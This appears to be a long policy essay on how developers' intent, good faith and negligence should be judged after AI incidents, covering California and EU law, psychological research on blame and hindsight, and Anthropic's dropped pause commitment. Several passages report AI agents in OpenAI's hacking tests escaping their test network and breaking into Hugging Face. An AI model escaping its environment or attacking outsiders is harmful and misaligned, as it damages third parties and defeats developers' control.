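Under strict liability, a developer's sincerity is irrelevant, but two recent laws give it some weight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and the largest may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. This does not apply to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

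SB 53's exception requires both good faith and due care, because it protects a developer's statement only if it was sincere and reasonable. Suppose a developer announces that it has sealed off all the environments in which it tests for catastrophic risks. Its managers believe this, but nobody has checked. The statement is sincere but probably not reasonable, so the exception wouldn't protect it. The exception covers only statements, so a developer can't use it to excuse a badly run test. The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, would be more forgiving in one respect. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, it would make smaller frontier developers liable for knowingly false statements. Presumably they wouldn't be liable for careless but sincere ones.

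The European Union gives good faith a more limited role. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not fully implement the code immediately, and would work with them instead of accusing them of a breach. This leniency was for the first year. The Commission's power to fine developers dates from 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so good faith alone is no defence, but it must take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

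European regulators inferred good faith from a company's signature, although signing requires little of a company on the day it signs. This was a sensible way to start a new system because companies needed time to adapt. But a signature is much weaker evidence of motive than a delayed launch or a cancelled training run.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and bills in late 2026

Hugging Face is the obvious company to test this in court, but Hiru News reports that its chief executive told CNN it would not sue OpenAI, although Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its IT network. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI instead on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) explains that LASST wants a court order against further hacking rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

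LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. This law suits its case better than the federal Act because LASST doesn't have to show that OpenAI wanted the break-in. LASST also invokes a California law, in force since January, that bars a developer from defending itself by saying that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, and the law doesn't establish that anyone at the company knew about the access. LASST therefore alleges that the agents acted knowingly, and that employees or officers had either actual knowledge or wilful blindness.

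From what OpenAI has published, it seems unlikely to have had actual knowledge of the attack, since it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer afterwards. Wilful blindness would require that someone suspected an attack on outsiders and chose not to look. If a court accepted the claim that a model's knowledge counts as its developer's, that would remove most of the difficulty Raj sees in holding companies responsible.

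LASST first has to show that it was harmed. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. California's courts have accepted this kind of injury from organisations before, so the point is arguable. Even a victory might achieve little, because the order LASST seeks would forbid OpenAI only from "knowingly" accessing systems without authorisation, and after another escape OpenAI could argue that, again, nobody knew it was happening.

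State and federal officials are pursuing the companies on broader grounds. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, after opening an inquiry that grew to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In late September he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, and Senator Josh Hawley has opened an inquiry into the autonomous attacks. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September.

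Congress has passed none of the main AI proposals. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The proposals differ a good deal on fault. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective designs and failures to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that the RISE Act would instead limit developers' liability in exchange for transparency. A Senate draft in September proposed a duty of care for AI companies, which would put something like negligence into federal law. The draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

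Developers have an interest in the outcome. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability, and that he opposed it. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills on frontier models, and thinks it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

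The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House published as a discussion draft in early December, is the proposal that best fits the testing incidents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would no longer have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended or knew of the attack. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

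## How people judge intent and blame

Jurors and people reading the news usually judge what a developer's staff wanted or should have expected after the harm has happened. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments on such judgements for about fifty years and found several predictable mistakes, most of which make unlucky developers look worse than they were.

### A chairman who doesn't care

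Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He wants as much profit as he can make, so the company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The rest of the participants read a version in which "help" replaced "harm".

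Most people who read the first version (82%) said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said that he had helped it intentionally. Yet he foresaw the effect just as clearly in both stories and cared just as little about it. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who orders soldiers into, or out of, the enemy's line of fire. Across both experiments, people rated the blame for the bad effect at 4.8 out of 6 on average and the praise for the good one at 1.4. Knobe suggests that this difference may explain why their judgments of intent differed, and that people call an effect intentional partly because they blame someone for it.

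The result is solid. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early research, lists replications with other stories, in another culture and with children. Philosophers disagree about what explains it. Knobe thinks that moral judgement helps determine how people use the word "intentionally". In his reply to two critics, Adams and Steadman, he notes that they accept that people talk this way. They suspect, though, that people say "intentionally" to express blame rather than to describe a state of mind. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposes that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts to get his profit. Similarly, a driver who takes a toll road pays the toll intentionally, even if he would rather not. A side benefit isn't a cost, so people don't see it as intentional in the same way.

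On any of these explanations, the answers of the 82% don't show that the harm was the chairman's aim or his means. He was sure it would happen and went ahead for the money, so he acted with knowledge rather than intent. People were right to blame him, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the blame that he wanted the harm. Mortoray's argument that AI companies intended their models' break-ins probably owes some of its appeal to the same mistake, although the companies, unlike the chairman, apparently weren't sure the harm would happen.

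### Blaming the machine

When an AI system causes harm, people also have to divide the blame between the system, its user and the companies behind it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In the first experiment, a user asks the AI to make money and the AI chooses the method. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. In both cases, participants put more blame on whichever of the two had chosen the crime.

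A later experiment added the developer. In one version, the company's own tests show that the AI can attack banks, and it releases the AI anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it never runs the tests. The first company looks reckless and the second negligent, but participants judged the two about equally, which is a concern if we rely on juries to tell recklessness from negligence. However, the user was a criminal in the first version and an ordinary customer in the second, and the criminal may have drawn some blame away from the developer. Only about 80 people read each version, so the researchers could also have missed a modest difference. Or the participants may have reasoned like attributionists, for whom a company that doesn't bother to test may care as little as one that ignores its test results.

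Blaming the AI has a practical drawback, because nobody can sue it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI agent deleting a business's files. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

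Three participants first divided the blame in a case about a leaked manuscript the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they had to divide it without the AI, one moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another spread it in proportion among the other three parties. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the company to 30%. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received a noticeably larger share. Some of that increase comes from dividing 100% among three parties instead of four, but in 27% of the answers the victim or the user gained more than this explains.

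This isn't always a mistake. In two of the four cases, the researchers wrote the company's part so that it didn't contribute to the harm, and the company that deploys an AI often didn't develop it. Still, one participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files and saw no separate fault in the company, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". A developer that describes an accident as the work of a rogue model may therefore avoid some blame without denying anything. Although California no longer lets developers argue in court that their AI acted autonomously, a juror may still think it did.

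### What experts expect of developers

Experts are much more inclined to hold developers responsible for addressing AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. The survey ran for three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks. For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 out of 5, meaning "highly" or "primarily" responsible. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public, whom the experts considered among the most vulnerable, mostly scored 2 or 3.

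These ratings are about who should prevent harm, not who is to blame for it. A lifeguard is responsible for swimmers' safety but isn't necessarily at fault if one drowns. The survey therefore can't show that OpenAI or Moonshot was at fault, and it ended before the incidents of 2026.

The survey is better evidence of the expectations a developer should have known it faced. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% within five years if current practices continued. That figure may well be too high, because people who study a risk tend to rate it higher than skilled forecasters do, and the most worried experts may have been more likely to take part. But after such a survey, a large developer can hardly claim that its field considered preventing hacking someone else's responsibility. It can't point to the governments' high scores either, because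 the experts rated each actor separately, so a high score for one didn't lower another's.

Even near-unanimity among experts wouldn't settle who ought to be responsible. Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement as largely normative, meaning it concerns values and more data won't resolve it.

### Knowing how it turned out

When people judge whether a developer should have foreseen a harm, they already know that it happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, tested how much such knowledge distorts judgement. His participants, mostly students in Israel, read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who didn't know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who read that the British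 had won gave them 57%. Others read, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won, and they put the Gurkhas' chances at 38%, compared with 21% among readers who didn't know the result.

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one people rated the reported outcome as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, the gap was still 9.2 points. The reported outcome also affected which facts people thought mattered. A remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed much more important to readers who believed the British had won than to those who believed they had lost. Similarly, a strange message on a server looks like an obvious warning once everyone knows what the agents did next.

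Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a success with 890 people in 2021 and two failures since. But other researchers have found the same bias in surgeons, nurses and voters, so it is probably real. Its size in any given case is uncertain.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested its effect on judgements of negligence. They gave 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. Keeping an operator there all winter, to raise the bridge if ice and debris piled up against it, would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage. By Learned Hand's formula, the city should pay for the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above

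B ÷ L = $100,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 10%

One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood, and 24% of them wanted the city to hire the operator. The others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 56.9% found the city negligent for not hiring one. In half of the trials, the judge warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently. The share who found against the city was almost the same with the warning (56.0%) as without it (57.7%).

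The participants were students deciding alone, whereas real jurors deliberate and hear instructions about the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that the planners may have been the ones who were wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet materialised. This possibility matters for AI developers, who had little experience of models escaping from tests before 2026. Correcting for hindsight therefore doesn't mean accepting a developer's own estimate of the risk if a competent developer would have known better.

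### Good decisions with bad results

People judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly how risky it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with heart pain. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated his doctor's decision to operate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether results should count, seven said no, but results had affected those seven students' ratings too. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect.

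The bias can also make cautious choices look worse. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man takes a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice lower if they learned he would have won the gamble. Whether OpenAI was sensible to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 depends on what it could have known then, though people still mock it for the decision.

Baron and Hershey point out that someone who can't find out what the decision-maker knew may reasonably suspect that a bad result came from a bad decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model escapes from 1 in 10 careless test programmes and 1 in 50 careful ones. An escape then multiplies the odds that the developer was careless by five. The absence of an escape lowers those odds by only about 8%, because most careless programmes don't have one either, so a clean record is poor evidence of care. Once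 investigators have the full records of what staff knew and did, the result should add almost nothing to the evidence.

### Moral luck

Suppose two developers each test a hacking model on a network that nobody has checked, and both networks turn out to be open to the internet. One model finishes its exercise and stops, but the other breaks into a hospital, and a patient dies. Almost everyone would blame the second developer more, even though the two differ only in what they couldn't control, and it seems unfair to blame people for that. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this kind of case famous in the 1970s under the name "moral luck".

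Some philosophers defend the common judgment, arguing that people are to blame for what they do as well as for how carelessly they do it, and that only the second developer has caused a death. Nagel added that luck also affects which situations people face and what characters they have. A small laboratory whose models have never been capable enough to escape has been lucky too, and if observers discounted all such luck, they might have nothing left to blame anyone for. Baron and Hershey think results are irrelevant to the quality of a decision, but they allow that punishing worse results more severely can make sense in practice, because a court often can't tell what someone knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were.

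The most convincing reply is that the second developer is to blame for more things than the first, but not to a greater degree. It owes the patient's family an explanation and compensation, while the first developer owes them nothing. But anyone deciding which of the two to trust with the next dangerous model has no reason to prefer the first. Nagel's point is harder to answer. It may show that blame is never completely fair, but that is hardly a reason to make blame depend even more on luck.

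### The same conduct, the same judgement

Investigators should reconstruct what the developer knew and could have found out at the time, and judge lucky and unlucky developers by the same standard of conduct. Warnings about hindsight seem to do little, so investigators need a procedure. They could take the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June, remove any sign of where it came from, and mix it with twenty alerts from other tests that ended harmlessly. Engineers who don't know which alert is which would then say which tests they would have stopped. If they would have stopped the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, either alone or along with nearly all the others, OpenAI's staff should have stopped it too. If they would have let it run along with most of the others, the staff's decision would look much more forgivable. Famous incidents are hard to disguise, so this would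 work best soon after an accident, before the details are public.

The rule applies just as strictly to lucky developers. Anthropic's false murder tip went to a spam folder, but the company's monitoring was no better than if a detective had spent a week on the tip. If nobody ever uses Kimi K3.1 Pro in a serious attack, Moonshot will still have published the weights before outside testers finished. Baron and Hershey observe that governments rarely set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. To treat developers alike, a regulator would have to inspect some test programmes in which nothing went wrong.

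## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment: judging a laboratory by its promises

Whether a developer has an accident depends so much on luck that people often judge it by its promises instead. Anthropic made the best-known promise in the industry, which was to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview.

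### From "we commit to pause" to "we cannot commit"

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. The original version (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the rules for a level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

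Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, still contained the words "we will pause training". But a footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made that exception the general approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

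| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Use stopgaps or withdraw the model; pause training if security is too weak | No general duty to pause |
| Rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk | Not bound by its own advice to the industry |
| Hacking | Experts must test for it before release of a level 3 model | Under study, with no threshold | No threshold |

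The last row helps explain why the policy didn't require Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. In 2025 Anthropic had at least mentioned tiered access and phased release as possible responses to a model with advanced hacking skills. The 2026 version omits both, though Anthropic later did something very similar with Project Glasswing.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could greatly accelerate research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, it also promises to delay its own until it matches their precautions. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are within months of one another and at least one is careless.

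### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answers

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models exist. Governments had done less than it hoped. One company might also be unable to achieve the strictest security, since a RAND report calls protection against the most capable states "currently not possible". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost.

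Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. If careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Suppose Anthropic adds an amount a to the world's risk, and its presence lowers the risk from each of its n rivals by h, through its research, example or lobbying. Staying in the race makes the world safer only if

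n × h > a

If Anthropic has four rivals and adds one percentage point of risk, h would have to be more than a quarter of a point. Nobody has measured h, and it could be negative if Anthropic's progress makes its rivals hurry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, concludes that the company's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". But a company is a poor judge of how much the world needs it, which is also a weakness of the replaceability argument.

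thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some now ask why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. Anthropic's example does carry weight, because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

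Anthropic also knew about competition when it made the promise, and it wrote its 2023 footnote about rivals specifically to avoid a "race to the bottom". A promise to pause unilaterally matters most when rivals won't pause, so their refusal is a weak reason to drop it. Anthropic can reply that it had expected governments to step in before the hardest levels arrived. It probably had, but it didn't make the promise conditional on that.

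### Honest revision or bad faith?

Suppose a brewery promises to stop drawing water from a river if the level falls below a painted mark. In a dry spring, with the water still just above the mark, it cancels the promise, reasoning that three breweries upstream never made one and will drain the river anyway. It tells the whole village why. The brewery hasn't lied, and it may be right about the river, but villagers who supported its licence because of the promise have good reason to feel let down and to wonder about its other promises.

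Like the brewery, Anthropic announced the change openly, publishing the new text with an explanation. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval. It also turned down the less honest option of keeping the promise but defining the higher levels so leniently that it could always comply. A company acting in bad faith would probably have preferred that option.

It is more doubtful that keeping the promise ever required much sacrifice from Anthropic. To its credit, the company switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that its model needed them. But by its own account the costs were "reasonable", and its review of the policy's first two and a half years mentions no pause.

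Anthropic also loosened the requirements as they came closer to applying. According to the policy's change log, it dropped a promise in March 2025 to define each level's tests before building models of the level below. In May, the month the level 3 safeguards took effect, it dropped the requirement that its security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Two weeks before the 2026 rewrite, it wrote that ruling out the next threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic openly says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it never had to keep the promise when doing so would have required a large sacrifice.

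In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals, on which it grades itself. The second report came out on time in August. In April Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on the policy, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes are useful, but they mostly require disclosure rather than restraint. Anthropic has already narrowed who is promised the unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It made that change in July, when it also promised to mark redactions in the public version.

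On balance, this looks like an honest revision of a promise that Anthropic should have made more carefully, but it is still a broken promise to anyone who joined or supported the company because of it. The closest thing to bad faith came later, in September, when the company cited the policy in its own defence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The article describes the policy as setting out when to slow development. That is now true only in narrow circumstances, so the description would mislead a reader who remembered the old version.

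### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, with Anthropic about to sell shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI even as it warns that such AI could escape human control. They say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them.

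The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 names by the next evening. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out how mixed the group is. It includes Nate Soares, whose institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns under the name Beff Jezos to speed AI up. The two can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical, but not on what a safe company would do. Some signers also have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. Others lack relevant expertise, since Glashow's Nobel Prize in physics doesn't qualify him to judge whether a test network was closed.

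The statement is partly right. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it announced and explained the February change, so the word "quietly" is unfair there. The signers concede that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and single it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Their complaint is therefore closer to an accusation of misleading advertising than to a finding that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or xAI.

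Anthropic had already answered similar criticism in September. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a spokesperson said the company had always been transparent about the risks, had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and was the first laboratory to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The last point does little to answer the charge that Anthropic weakened that framework.

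### What people who leave can tell us

That September reply was to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, quotes his warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

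Insiders are most useful as witnesses to particular events. If Robinson said that a manager had cut a warning from a safety report, investigators could compare the drafts. They can't check a general description like "broken" in the same way, although it fits what OpenAI has disclosed about warnings that never reached its leaders. Coxon can compare two companies from experience, which few outsiders can do, but a researcher usually sees a team's priorities rather than the board's reasons. Working at a laboratory also doesn't give anyone special knowledge of how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

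Employees who resign in protest tend to be the most worried, while those who stay have salaries and often shares to protect. Testimony against the employer is therefore especially valuable when it comes from people who stay. Nolan reports that two current Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. Hubinger evidently shares much of Coxon's fear but still thinks it right to stay. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, but judged current models to be low-risk.

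The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagrees. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, he urged safety-minded staff to leave. The best argument for leaving is that such people lend their skill and reputation to a race they think is dangerous. But they are also the people most likely to stop a suspicious test, which nobody at OpenAI did in June, and that is the best argument for staying. If they all left, the silence of the remaining staff would no longer reassure anyone. Silence also offers little reassurance unless staff are free to speak, so the benefits of Anthropic's written promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to suppress safety concerns outweigh its drawbacks.

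### What an indifferent company would not do

Any company can publish principles, because doing so costs little and makes it look good. Whether an act counts as a costly signal depends on more than its price. Let C be the cost of an act, R what the company gets back in reputation, sales or avoided trouble, and V the value that a sincere company places on the harm it prevents. An indifferent company acts if R is greater than C, and a sincere one acts if R + V is greater than C. The act distinguishes them only when

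R < C < R + V

Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a model costs a company $300 million in sales and earns it goodwill worth $100 million. A sincere company that values preventing the model's harm at $400 million would delay, but a company that cares only about profit would not. If the goodwill were worth $350 million, both would delay, and outsiders would learn nothing about motive from the delay.

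A signature is among the weakest signals of a laboratory's intent, because signing requires so little. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) records that, among eight AI companies, only Z.ai's chief executive had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Z.ai later published the powerful open-weight model GLM-5.2. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for companies to coordinate on the speed of development but did not require either company to slow down alone. The signatures of ordinary employees may be more informative. There were more than 1,100 in all, 533 of them from Anthropic, and 267 people signed anonymously, perhaps because they thought signing carried some risk.

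Delays, lost revenue and outside investigations are expensive for a developer, but accepting them often serves its commercial interests too. Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month in April because its checks couldn't keep up with new exercises, and its product teams stopped work on most new features during the security effort. Both were expensive, but faulty exercises produce a worse model, and a thief who took Mythos would have Anthropic's most valuable asset. A competent company that cared only about money might have done the same, so these acts are better evidence of due care than of good faith.

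Withholding Mythos Preview is harder to explain that way, though R was probably large. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) notes that both companies were issuing warnings while trying to raise capital. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, Anthropic filed for its share sale on 1 June, about a week after closing a $65 billion funding round. The delay is still fairly good evidence, because investors may like a reputation for caution but also want revenue. OpenAI's training pauses are similar, though prosecutors were already watching.

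Admitting outside investigators is a strong signal of good faith when they can choose what to examine and publish what they find, because the company can't know beforehand how much the findings will damage it. A company with a lot to hide should expect serious damage. The signal weakens each time the company narrows the questions or keeps the right to remove material before publication.

### Lobbying as evidence

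Lobbying shows which rules a company is willing to accept, and a private draft shows this better than a speech. Anthropic's lobbying also bears on its dropped promise, because the company said it couldn't pause alone while governments failed to bind everyone. If it meant that, it should be pressing for a law that binds everyone.

The bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, is disappointing by that standard. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and that the evaluators who test models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

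The draft is moderate evidence that Anthropic wants regulation, but not much more of it than the company can comfortably accept. A company that feared its rivals' recklessness more than its own inconvenience would probably have asked for a power that officials could use before a catastrophe was imminent. There are innocent explanations, though. A weak bill may be the only kind that Congress will pass, and Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after losing Fable 5 for over two weeks because of a letter that didn't specify the danger.

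Its position on open weights suggests the opposite. In July Nvidia's chief executive led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Commercial interest alone doesn't explain the refusal. Restrictions would help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and loses customers to cheap downloadable ones, but Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models, and they signed. The refusal also strained Anthropic's relations with developers and policymakers just before its share sale. The State of AI reports that Amodei denied wanting a ban, so the refusal may reflect a real worry about models that nobody can recall.

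### Grading the laboratories

Few people have time to weigh all this for every company, so ratings are popular. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which also drafted the strict-liability bill. The institute compiles evidence on a list of indicators, and reviewers use it to grade each company in areas such as risk assessment. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led in risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and work with external testers.

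That last result shows how little a rating can reveal about daily practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the index on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The reviewers may have been right that OpenAI's tests were the most extensive in the industry, but they could hardly have known that its agents had already escaped from the network the tests ran on, because OpenAI had published nothing about the escape.

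Some indicators also give companies credit for signals that take little effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists warnings that companies' leaders have given in interviews and before Congress. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own controls. Mistral has a point about business customers, but a criminal who downloads a model won't add safety controls to it.

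The institute isn't a neutral judge either. It campaigns for stricter rules, and its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement against Anthropic. The grades may still be right, and a campaigning group may look harder for faults than a neutral one. But the index is best read as a guide to what companies have published and promised. A high grade is weak evidence that a company would keep an expensive promise, and a company may get a failing grade because it never made any promises.
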